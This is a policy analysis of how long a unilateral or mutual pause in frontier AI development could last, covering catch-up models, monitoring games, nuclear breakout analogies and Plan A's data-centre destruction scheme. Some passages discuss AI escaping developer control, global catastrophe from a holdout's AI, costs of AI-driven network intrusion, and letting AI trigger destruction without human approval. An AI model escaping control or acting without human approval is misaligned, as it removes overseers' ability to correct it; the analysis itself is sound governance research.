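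A deployed-model lead still has some value against this kind of misuse. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. A pause would at first give defenders more of this time, because a holdout six months behind might need eight to 12 months to reach the frozen models. But once the holdout passed those models, defenders could no longer examine new abilities in advance, and would have to respond to new attacks with older tools.

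### Threats that grow with scale

A country that wants to attack thousands of networks at once has to run many copies of its model, so compute should matter more here. But hacking has become so cheap that a compute lead may not matter much. At $168 each, breaking into 10,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost less than $2 million. Weaker models cost even less to run. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

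Real networks have defenders who respond, so actual campaigns would cost more. Even so, America's seven-to-one advantage in computing power would hardly prevent a Chinese campaign of this size. The advantage may be more useful for defense than for attack, because defenders have to look for every way in and an attacker needs only one.

Extra copies also don't make up for a weaker model very well. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 small programs, each with one deliberate flaw. A single agent found and confirmed the flaw in 50.8% of its runs. Three agents working separately, with only the best result counting, raised this to 64.2%, at about two and a half times the cost per confirmed flaw. Three agents would have succeeded 88% of the time if each had an independent 50.8% chance on every program, so they must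 often have failed on the same programs.

Coordination lowered success rates in some cases. Agents that voted on the most likely flaw succeeded in 45.8% of runs, and those that followed a central planner in 36.7%. David and Gervais tested older models on small programs. Teamwork may help on larger targets. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compared a lone agent, isolated agents working in parallel and a team that could communicate. It used the team for its main tests on simulated networks because the team could coordinate across different parts of a network.

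Compute should matter more for continuous work, such as analysing a country's phone calls and camera footage or supplying "virtual employees" to its factories and offices. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that access to advanced chips may come to define a nation's power. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), proposes a measure called National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. If the United States paused, it could remain well ahead on this measure even after China's models had caught up.

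### Does adoption matter more than the best model?

AI output is worth little if nobody uses it. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

Chan makes a similar argument about China in his April 2026 testimony. He says the United States would have "the decisive advantage" if everything came down to compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years. But Chan thinks China is mostly competing to make models more efficient, get more people to use them and build AI into physical products.

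China has advantages in the last of these. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robot makers share many suppliers with China's electric car, phone and battery industries. Chan thinks American robotics companies may struggle to match Chinese production, even though some have better software. The same would presumably apply to weapons. A country might use a better model to design a better drone, but it would still need factories to build the drone in large numbers.

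Chan still wants the United States to keep its edge in frontier models, and he notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about building AGI. He is an outsider who infers Chinese aims largely from national plans and from what Chinese companies do. Those companies have been short of chips, so their priorities might change if one of them had the world's best model and enough compute to exploit it.

How much adoption matters depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. Pruet and colleagues argue that gradual improvement gives a country with slightly worse models time to benefit from using them well, while abrupt jumps could make even a small lead decisive. They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few areas. Hacking looks like one of those areas, since OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt at Zero Energy to solving it every time.

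### Is a temporary lead decisive?

In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch distinguish two kinds of race. A definite race has a finish line and a permanent winner, so it doesn't matter who is ahead halfway. An indefinite race has no finish line. Competitors can recover from a loss, but whoever is behind at any moment is vulnerable. Their example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which each country could respond to the other's new ships by building more of its own.

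Prasad and Welch consider AI an indefinite race and conclude that the United States must not fall behind, even briefly. They especially worry about leaders who think their country is strong now but won't be for long. Japan's leaders believed this in 1941, when they decided to attack the United States. Prasad and Welch think China's leaders might be tempted to move against Taiwan if China reached parity with the United States in AI and they didn't expect it to last.

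But some of the history they cite suggests that a temporary lead can be worth little. The economic historian Mark Harrison found that Germany and Japan had better forces early in the Second World War but lost to the much larger Allied economies. By that analogy, compute and factories would matter more in a long conflict than a year with a better model.

A temporary lead could still be decisive if it produced a weapon that a country could use before its rival caught up. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several possibilities, including sensors that reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A country could use the cyberweapon almost at once, though its victim might still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The sensors would threaten that ability to retaliate, but a country would first have to develop, build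 and install them. In an example from Pruet and colleagues, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, and the military consequences arrive by 2040. A lead of a year or two is therefore more worrying for cyberweapons than for systems that take years to build.

People who think the race has a finish line usually mean superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it would speed up all later military innovation, and that a country that had it alone might dominate the rest. If that is right, the main question is which country builds it first, and a follower's temporary lead matters only if it helps the follower build superintelligence.

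In Gan's model of an agreement, a paused country loses its strategic position once a rival's secret project overtakes it. But in his simulation, the leader still completes takeoff first after a 36-month pause, so Gan acknowledges that the secret project wouldn't be decisive if what matters is completing takeoff first.

There are also possibilities in between. For two equally capable countries, Gan measures a breakout in months of full-speed progress from the Automated Coder. The table uses his equations to apply that measure to his leader and follower, both for the 58-to-1 chip gap his figures imply and for today's gap of roughly seven to one. The leader stays paused throughout, and the initial lag and chip growth are the same as before.

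| What counts as decisive | When the follower achieves it, with the leader's chips at 58 to 1 | At 7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Having the better model | Month 12 | Month 8 |
| A lead worth six months of full-speed progress | Month 28 | Month 17 |
| A lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress | Month 39 | Month 25 |
| Completing takeoff | Month 48 | Month 32 |

At seven to one, the answer ranges from month eight to month 32, depending on the definition. A leader that restarted after 24 months would still finish first, but by then the follower would have a lead worth about 11 months. A government that cares only about superintelligence might accept that, but one worried about cyberweapons would probably want to restart much sooner.

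### Accidents at the holdout

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a country that loses control of its AI while rushing for superiority endangers every other country. The participants can suffer from such an accident even if they are far ahead. The risk depends on how powerful the holdout's own AI is and how carefully the holdout works.

Gan includes this risk by treating the follower's AI as a second source of catastrophe. He assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. In one case, the leader never pauses but spends only 2.5% of its compute to make models more capable, and the chance of a global catastrophe is 57%. The follower's AI accounts for 33 percentage points of this and the leader's for 24. The totals depend on Gan's assumption that development at full speed carries a 75% risk, but the split shows that a follower can be the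 larger danger without ever taking the lead.

A lead could protect the participants if they had a way to use it. Gan calculates that a 24-month pause by both countries would leave a 7% chance of catastrophe if the first country to complete takeoff could end the danger everywhere, for example by intervening to defend against the other's AI. The chance would be 79% if each country's AI remained dangerous until that country completed its own takeoff. Gan doesn't explain how an intervention would work, and a nuclear-armed rival might resist it.

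There is little evidence about how careful a Chinese holdout would be. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 is much further behind on safety than on capability, but safeguards against misuse are a poor guide to how a developer would handle AI that might escape its control. China presented a network of AI safety organisations in Paris in February 2025. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay whose author attended the presentation, describes the organisations' work on testing models as advanced. It also argues that American policy towards China has blocked cooperation on safety. If so, trying to preserve a lead could make an accident at the holdout more likely.

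### Is it a race at all?

The same essay argues that neither country can win, and that it is dangerous to believe whoever reaches AGI first will gain a decisive advantage. Neither side will know how close the other is, the essay warns, so either might attack the other's data centres as a precaution. China might also act against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips, if it thought American companies were about to succeed. The essay adds that American policymakers focus on this speculative advantage and ignore what AI could do for medicine or climate science, in China as elsewhere.

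The 2025 essay is less convincing on military uses. It says China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces. That may be true, but Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence, and they could adapt open-weight models without the developers' help.

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that states will compete, but they doubt that anyone could simply race to dominance. They expect rivals to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close, by hacking it or, in the extreme, by striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, having more chips doesn't guarantee that a country will reach dominance first, because its rivals have most reason to stop it when it is close.

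A pause could also worry Chinese leaders, though American writers mostly worry that China will catch up. A paused United States would still have about seven times China's computing power, and China couldn't be sure when the United States would restart. The better prepared the United States was to resume, the less reason Chinese leaders would have to expect parity to last. Prasad and Welch think they might take a risk over Taiwan in that situation. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's advance; this applies to China as much as to the United States.

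## How long can a pause last before there is too little time to respond?

A country that pauses alone has to resume improving its models before the holdout overtakes them, so it can pause for at most the catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to reach a halted leader, so a leader that could restart overnight could pause for the full 12 months. A leader that needed a 100-day training run to produce a better model would have to start the run during month nine. A leader that needed nine months to rebuild its teams could pause for only three months.

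The limits are tighter if the holdout does more research of its own. At today's chip ratio of about seven to one, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of eight months. The training run would then have to start within five months, and a leader that needed nine months to rebuild its teams couldn't pause at all without losing its lead. The holdout's released models give some idea of how close it is, but it may have better unreleased ones, so a careful leader would restart even earlier.

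The AI Futures Project expects the United States to gain "at most a year or so" by slowing down alone, whereas an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. Even one year could be valuable. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause spent on safety research lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. These figures assume that the first country to complete takeoff can end the danger from the other country's AI. If it can't, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

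### Why slowing down differs from stopping

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. It still loses time to respond, because the gap shrinks. Suppose the leader advances at speed ν. With the follower's own research a and rate of diffusion δ as before, the gap G changes by

dG/dt = ν − a − δG

If ν is greater than a, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ and the follower never draws level.

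If the leader in the earlier example slows from 16.7 units a month to five, the gap shrinks from 100 units to about 12 and stays there. If the leader then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in about three months instead of 12 months.

In Gan's calibration, the leader has to use as many chips as the follower does for research on making models more capable if it is to stay ahead. That takes about 0.86% of the leader's total compute, or 1.7% of the compute it would use for research at full speed, when research gets half the total.

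Like the one-year catch-up estimate, this figure depends on the follower having very little research compute. If the leader had seven times as many chips and the follower put half of its chips into research, the leader would need to put about 7% of its own into research. Against a rival with equal compute, the leader couldn't slow down at all. The figure also depends on both chip stocks growing equally fast. If the leader stopped buying chips, it would have to use a growing share of its compute to stay ahead.

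Gan simulated different ways to slow down and found that some leave little time to respond. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader halted at the worst moment.

| What the leader does | Shortest catch-up time | Chance of global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 9.9 months | 80% |
| 5% of compute on capability, 25% on safety | 4.5 months | 41% |
| 2.5% on capability, 5% on safety | 2.9 months | 57% |
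| 0.85% on capability, 5% on safety | Almost none | 72% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 3.9 months | 87% |
| Keeps its own monthly risk below a ceiling | 1.5 months | 97% |

The results in the last two rows conflict with the AI Futures Project's preference for policies that slow development late in takeoff, when the AI is most dangerous and extra time is most useful. A risk ceiling does lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe, from 75% to 65%. But the follower, which isn't bound by the ceiling, draws close to the leader just when both have very powerful AI, and this adds more danger than the leader has removed. This result applies to a leader that slows down while its rival races, so it isn't evidence against a ceiling that both countries observe.

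### Why the time to respond shrinks in a mutual pause

Now suppose that both countries agree to stop capability research while they continue safety research and keep adding chips. The follower stays six months behind. If it secretly resumes development, the leader has until the follower catches up to find out and restart. This is the response window, and the leader keeps its lead only if

detection time + restart time < catch-up time

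In Gan's calibration, the window is 12.0 months at the start of the pause. It falls to 8.6 months by month 12 and 5.7 by month 24, even though neither country's models have changed. The window shrinks because compute doubles every six months, which doubles research speed every year. A secret project that begins in month 24 therefore does its own research four times as fast as one that begins on the first day. The window shrinks by only about half because part of the project's progress comes from studying the leader's frozen model, which extra chips don't speed up.

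A detection standard that works at first can therefore fail later. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret project are in time if it begins on the first day. If it begins in month 12, the follower will have been ahead for more than a month when they find it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) writes that an agreement provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model.

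If neither country added chips, the window wouldn't shrink.

### How much monitoring is enough?

Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but cheap enough that both countries prefer paying for it to racing. Gan models this as a game with a payoff for each outcome. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. If monitors catch a cheating country in time, the other restarts and both race, getting 1.0 each.

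Cooperation is possible only if

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η

The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, measured as the monthly rate at which monitors would detect a secret project. It rises with the temptation to cheat, ξ, and falls with the response window, w. The right side is the most monitoring either country would accept, which is the gain from pausing rather than racing, C − R, divided by the cost of each unit of monitoring, η.

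The gain is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 and Gan sets the cost at 27, so the countries would pay for at most 0.056 findings a month. The temptation to cheat depends on how much successful cheating adds to the value of a race (2.2) compared with how much a pause adds (1.5). The natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5 is 0.383. The condition then holds if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

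The follower's window falls to that length at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a secret project, but it would cost the countries more than the pause is worth to them. By month 24, a pause with enough monitoring is worth only 0.70 to each country, so both would prefer to race.

A slow restart brings this date forward. The date moves to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. Each month of delay shortens the possible pause by about four months, because the window shrinks by only about a quarter of a month for each month of the pause. With a delay of more than 5.1 months, the agreement couldn't begin at all. A country that lets its research teams scatter would restart more slowly, which makes cheating more attractive to its rival from the first day.

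Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going until month 31.8, near the end of the 36-month pause Gan considers. Doubling the cost would rule out the agreement from the start, and by his figures an increase of about three-quarters would be enough. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but Daley argues that monitoring also exposes secrets, since data that reveal a forbidden training run may also reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. If governments take that exposure into account, the agreement could end much earlier than Gan calculates.

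In this game, the monitoring that deters cheating at the start has only a 32% chance of finding a secret project within 12 months. That makes cheating no better than complying on average, but about two out of three secret projects would still succeed. A 90% chance of detection would require about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

The calculation so far covers how long the United States would have to respond to China. China would face the same problem, since the United States could secretly resume with many more chips. In Gan's main example, China always has 12 months to respond. If China's response time also shrinks as chips accumulate, and an American project becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, China has 7.0 months to respond by month 12 and 3.9 by month 24. The agreement then lasts only until month 12.4, and China runs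 short of time before the United States does.

### One model lead, very different dangers

If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, a comparison of the two countries' models would show the same lead as before. But at the start of the pause, this follower could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even with nothing to copy. The table also includes an estimate for today's chip ratio, interpolated from the cases Gan reports.

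| Compute, leader against follower | Window at the start | At month 12 | At month 24 | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 to 1 (Gan's main case) | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 | Month 18.9 |
| 7 to 1 | About 8 | About 5 | About 3 | About month 4 |
| Equal | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Can't begin |

Deterring the rival with equal compute takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring at the start. At half the monitoring cost, the critical window would be 3.45 months and an agreement could begin, but by Gan's equations the agreement would last less than five months. At the original cost, an agreement could begin only if the leader were at least 11.6 months ahead. A lead of 4.9 months would be enough against a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute and nothing to copy.

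A pause between countries with equally good models is even harder, because a secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. If simply having the better model is decisive, no amount of monitoring can prevent cheating. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, and until month 22.8 if only completing takeoff is decisive. Plan A would hold two equal countries at the same level for five years, much longer than either period, though the figures don't transfer directly because Plan A's pause would come at a later stage of AI than they assume.

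Gan assumes that a cheating country can secretly run its normal research programme on all its usual chips. Plan A would make that very difficult if inspectors had traced most of the chips. If the equal rival could put only a tenth of its usual chips into a hidden project, it would need about 11 months to catch up instead of 4.4.

### Which of these numbers did anyone measure?

Very few of the inputs to Gan's model, apart from the six-month lag, are based on evidence. Gan fitted the follower's research speed and rate of diffusion to the AI Futures Project's one-year judgement, and chose the square-root rule, the growth of compute, the cost of monitoring and the value each country places on survival and control. Gan says there is no evidence on which to base those national values. The scores also depend on assumed chances of catastrophe of 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and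 40% if both do.

The finding that the window shrinks is firmer than the date, because it holds in every version of the model where compute keeps growing and the window isn't already zero. Doubling the length of takeoff only moves the date from month 18.9 to 19.1. Faster compute growth matters much more. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. Gan's six-month doubling time may already be too short, since it means compute quadruples each year, and the world's chip stock only roughly tripled in 2025.

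Whether a pause can hold also depends on the assumed risks, because a threat to restart works only if the country would carry it out. In the full takeoff simulation, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join the race, so the follower has no reason to fear detection. After six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the takeoff is much less dangerous, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain less by pausing and would give up the pause almost immediately at the original cost of monitoring.

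Governments would have to choose some of these numbers even if scientists could measure the rest. Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty the countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

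### Could breakout time set the limit?

Nuclear negotiators have used a simpler standard, breakout time, which usually means how long a country would need to produce enough material for one nuclear bomb. In 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The limits were meant to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. Before the deal, it was two to three months, according to the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*. Iran had to cut its uranium stockpile by 98% and its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from nearly 20,000 to 6,104.

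The one-year breakout time was supposed to give other countries time to respond, but it wasn't going to last. President Obama told NPR (2015) that by years 13 to 15, advanced centrifuges could reduce the breakout time "almost down to zero". The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* estimated that it would fall to about ten weeks in year 13 and less than three weeks in year 16, even if Iran kept every promise. Better centrifuges would have shortened the response time much as extra chips do in Gan's model, but the decline would have taken more than a decade, whereas the response time in Gan's model halves in two years.

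A proposal from September 2026 would apply the same standard to AI. The limit on permitted AI would depend on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from that limit to dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The target for this breakout time is at least two to three years, partly because estimates are so uncertain. If the real figure were a third of the estimate, slow-moving institutions would still have about a year to respond. Regulators could allow better models if they set a stricter limit on how many chips anyone could own, and would lower the limit on models if someone published a more efficient method.

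Breakout time measures how far a country is from dangerous AI, while Gan's response window measures how far it is from the leader's model. Two countries could both be three years from dangerous AI while one was four months from overtaking the other. A government mainly worried about catastrophe would care about breakout time, and one worried about its rival would care about the response window.

The main difficulty with the proposal is that AI may already be too close to the danger. The proposal estimates that self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so a target breakout time of two to three years would require going back to weaker models. It suggests destroying at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which the proposal estimates are only six to eight months behind. Going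 back to their level would give a breakout time of roughly 18 to 32 months. To extend 18 months to 36, regulators would have to halve the speed of research, which by the square-root rule means leaving a potential cheat with a quarter of the chips.

Even that may be optimistic, because the people who built the destroyed models would remember how they did it. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) makes the same point about Iran, where restrictions could lengthen the time to a bomb but couldn't undo what its scientists had learned. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that it would also be hard to check that a country had deleted a model, and warns that once AI can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for someone with few chips.

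Breakout time is also hard to estimate. Estimates for uranium use an agreed quantity, 25 kilograms of highly enriched material, and the United States reportedly ran centrifuges of Iran's older type to test its assumptions. Even so, estimates in June 2020 ranged from three to six months, partly because outsiders knew less about Iran's newer machines. AI has no agreed quantity, and nobody has run such a test. Within the AI Futures Project alone, members' median dates for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030, a spread as long as the three-year target.

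A short breakout time is also weak evidence of what a country intends. By mid-2020, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had begun to breach its limits, Iran's breakout time had fallen to between a quarter and half of what it had been. Yet the US State Department found that Iran wasn't working on a weapon. The Arms Control Association adds that a country with enough material still has to build the bomb, which former American officials thought might take Iran another year. There may be no such extra time with AI, since a developer can start using a dangerous model as soon as training ends.

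A breakout limit also depends on whether inspectors can see what it covers. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran hasn't let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and they can no longer verify its stockpile of nearly weapons-grade uranium. AI models would be harder to track than uranium, because a country that shut out inspectors could copy its best model to another data centre the same day.

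## Which pause terms preserve the ability to resume, and what do they risk?

A country that can restart AI development quickly can stay paused for longer, because it needs less warning that a rival is catching up. A participant therefore has good reason to keep its chips running, its teams together and its methods up to date. But the same preparations make a restart faster and more dangerous, and give rivals less warning. If the United States could return to full speed within a week, China might decide it was safer to restart first.

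A participant is safer if it has more chips and better methods than its rivals, but a restart becomes more dangerous as everyone's combined chips and methods grow. Ideally, the terms of a pause would preserve the participant's advantage while limiting the total, but few of the proposed terms do both. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose mainly limits the total, by restricting research as well as chips. That suits a halt that could last decades, but it would leave participants slow to respond if a country outside the agreement got ahead.

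### The nuclear test moratorium

Governments faced a similar dilemma over nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a ban, without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume, though it didn't. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest human-made explosion ever. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design that bomb, recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev had told the weapons scientists in July that he had decided to resume testing.

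The United States was better prepared to test underground than in the atmosphere. It exploded a bomb underground in Nevada on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the first Soviet test. Atmospheric tests needed ships, aircraft and a site in the Pacific, and the first American one didn't take place until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Politics caused part of the delay. President Kennedy ordered preparations in November but waited until March to announce that the tests would go ahead.

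In his March address, Kennedy ruled out another informal moratorium. He said his government had considered constant readiness and found it unworkable, because the country couldn't keep its best scientists concentrating on an experiment that might never happen, or keep large laboratories on standby in case another country broke an agreement.

The next year's treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The heads of the American armed forces supported it on condition that the United States kept testing underground, maintained strong weapons laboratories, stayed able to resume atmospheric tests promptly and got better at detecting foreign tests. Underground testing made readiness more practical by giving the scientists real work, which solved much of the problem Kennedy had described. The United States kept a base on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific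 available for decades, and neither it nor the Soviet Union tested in the atmosphere again. Readiness to resume didn't end that ban, though other things may have preserved it.

During an AI pause, safety research and small experiments could serve the same purpose as underground testing. But the comparison fails in other ways. Fallout and shock waves reveal nuclear tests to other countries, while a training run leaves no comparable trace outside the data centre. In 1961 the United States also had many times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so it could tolerate being eight months late. A country eight months behind in a race between self-improving AIs might never catch up. A paused AI developer can also add chips every month, whereas an idle test site doesn't become more powerful.

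### What each term does to the leads

The effect of a term depends on whether the rival accepts it too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August that he might regret an aspect of Plan A, in which little important happens until the United States has a deal with China. He now thinks serious American rules could come first and make a deal more likely. China would then still be a holdout when the rules took effect, as assumed in the table.

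| Term for participants | Deployed-model lead | Compute lead | Resumption capacity | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute serves customers | Shrinks | Survives if revenue pays for new chips | High, since chips can return to research | A very fast restart |
| Teams move to safety research | Shrinks | Little effect | Teams stay together | Rivals suspect preparations |
| Companies publish their research | Shrinks faster | Little effect | Loses the advantage of secret methods | Anyone can use the methods |
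| Chip production stops | Shrinks | Shrinks | Falls relative to the holdout's | The holdout ends up with more chips |
| Reserve chips go into storage | Little effect | Survives in storage | Survives, after a delay | Rivals see a stockpile |
| Leaving requires notice | Shrinks during the wait | Little effect | Delayed by the notice period | The restart comes too late |

If a pause lets companies use their chips only to serve customers, they keep earning money to buy more chips. A reader of Forethought's post on Plan A considers this income a large part of the problem. The reader thinks today's models aren't close to causing an intelligence explosion themselves, but revenue from them pays for the chips that would make a later explosion much more dangerous.

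Data centre design could slow the switch back to research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that limiting the bandwidth between chips would make a data centre extremely inefficient for training, but still usable for inference, such as answering customers' questions. A participant would have to rewire it before training a large model, which would take time and might give rivals some warning. But the same chips could still run large numbers of AI systems doing research, because that is also inference.

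Moving researchers to safety work keeps them employed and familiar with the latest models. This could let a leader pause for much longer than if it had to rebuild its teams afterwards. But some of their work will also make models more capable. A Plan A author, replying to comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, thought it was probably impossible to make AI safe without some progress in capabilities. Rivals would also struggle to tell a safety team from a capability team that was waiting for the pause to end.

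Publishing the research would ease that suspicion, because rivals could see what the teams were doing. Plan A would make public all activity in the data centres that train new models. Participants would lose any lead based on secret methods, and they couldn't regain it by leaving the deal. Companies would also have less reason to pay for research that competitors could copy. Plan A presents this as an advantage, but it may not slow research much. According to a podcaster who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author accepted in an interview that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

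Stopping chip production is the riskiest of these terms for a country that adopts it alone. If the other country's chip stock grew 2.25-fold a year, even a seven-to-one lead would be gone in about two years and five months. If both countries stopped, the ratio would stay the same.

The ability to resume also depends on what happens to chip factories. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed destroying them and the machines that equip them, and guessed that rebuilding the industry and training advanced models again would then take 10 to 20 years. Almost nobody could resume quickly after that. Another reader warned that a halt could do more harm than good if companies kept improving chips and building factories in the meantime, because AI would advance much faster once the halt ended.

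A stored reserve of chips preserves a compute lead without speeding up research during the pause. However, the chips would need buildings and electricity before use, and they would become outdated. If chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year, new ones would offer about 14 times as much computing per dollar after ten years. An old reserve is therefore most useful when nobody can make new chips quickly.

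### How much notice should a country give?

Finke recommends that a country be able to leave an agreement after four months' notice if extraordinary events require it. The figure is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to complete, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12. If participants gave notice on the day construction started, they would be free to exceed the limit by the time the outside country could begin training. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements, though the 1963 test ban requires only three.

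This calculation doesn't work for China, which already has large data centres. At today's chip ratio, China might need eight months to match a frozen American model. Four months' notice followed by a 100-day training run would leave the United States less than a month to realise that China was catching up. A shorter notice period would help, but would give other participants less time to respond to an American restart.

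Leaving out an exit clause could be worse for a country that needed to restart. Finke cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a country can generally leave such a treaty only if all parties agree. The convention makes an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties didn't foresee. Finke thinks a holdout with a realistic chance of building better AI is a likely example, but anyone negotiating a pause today would foresee that change.

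A pause could instead expire on a fixed date unless its members renewed it. A near end date would encourage researchers to stay, but developers who expected the pause to lapse would use the final months to prepare to restart, and might all do so on the same day. Finke suggests that the agreement might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

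Plan A is meant to limit the total more directly. If the deal collapsed, the United States and China would lose the data centres they had built under it and return to roughly the chips they had before. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the aim as making progress "reversible". Both countries would have switches that could destroy the new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada.

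Plan A's data centres would be easy to destroy by design, unlike the projects that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could do without this arrangement but would be riskier. He imagines the deal breaking down after a few years, perhaps because of a conflict over Taiwan, when the world has ten or a hundred times as much compute as at the start. Each country would suspect the other of racing to superintelligence, and they might fire missiles at each other's data centres. He hopes that an agreed way of destroying them would be less likely than missiles to start a world war.

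Tom Davidson of Forethought, who is sympathetic to Plan A overall, doubts that the threat would work. The other country would first have to detect the cheating. If the accumulated chips made an intelligence explosion hundreds of times as fast, as he calculates, it could be over before anyone was sure it had begun. Kokotajlo more recently guessed that ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast, which implies a smaller speedup but could still leave only days. The other country would then have to destroy the data centres quickly, perhaps while the cheating country defended them. More than two AI powers would complicate this further. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

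Davidson is most concerned about whether leaders would carry out the threat. If the United States cheats, China can destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it can keep its own and join the race. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear first strike, but here it could deter a country from punishing a cheat.

Carrying out the threat would also mean destroying far more than data centres, because a country that still had its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild them. Forethought thinks the destruction would have to include most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying whole industries. One fix he suggests is letting very reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. That would make the threat more believable,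 but a false alarm could then ruin both economies.

A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan adds that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear signal, such as radar detecting missiles in flight, whereas experts might disagree about whether a country had started a dangerous AI project. A government might also trigger the destruction for another reason, such as believing that its economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's. And the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point, beyond leaders bargaining with and threatening each other. An author replied that the group would accept a better structure if someone proposed one, and that the plan would improve on the present situation even without it.

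### How close would China come to parity?

By Forethought's figures, Plan A would cut America's compute advantage over China to less than two to one by 2040, when America would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. The advantage would return to ten to one only if both countries lost all their compute except their stored reserves, of which America would hold 80% and China 8%.

These shares make the threat of destruction protect the United States better than it protects China. If China cheated, the United States would have a strong reason to carry out the threat, because it would regain most of its old advantage. If the United States cheated, China could punish it only by weakening its own relative position. Equal reserves would make China's threat more believable, but the United States would then have no compute lead to rely on.

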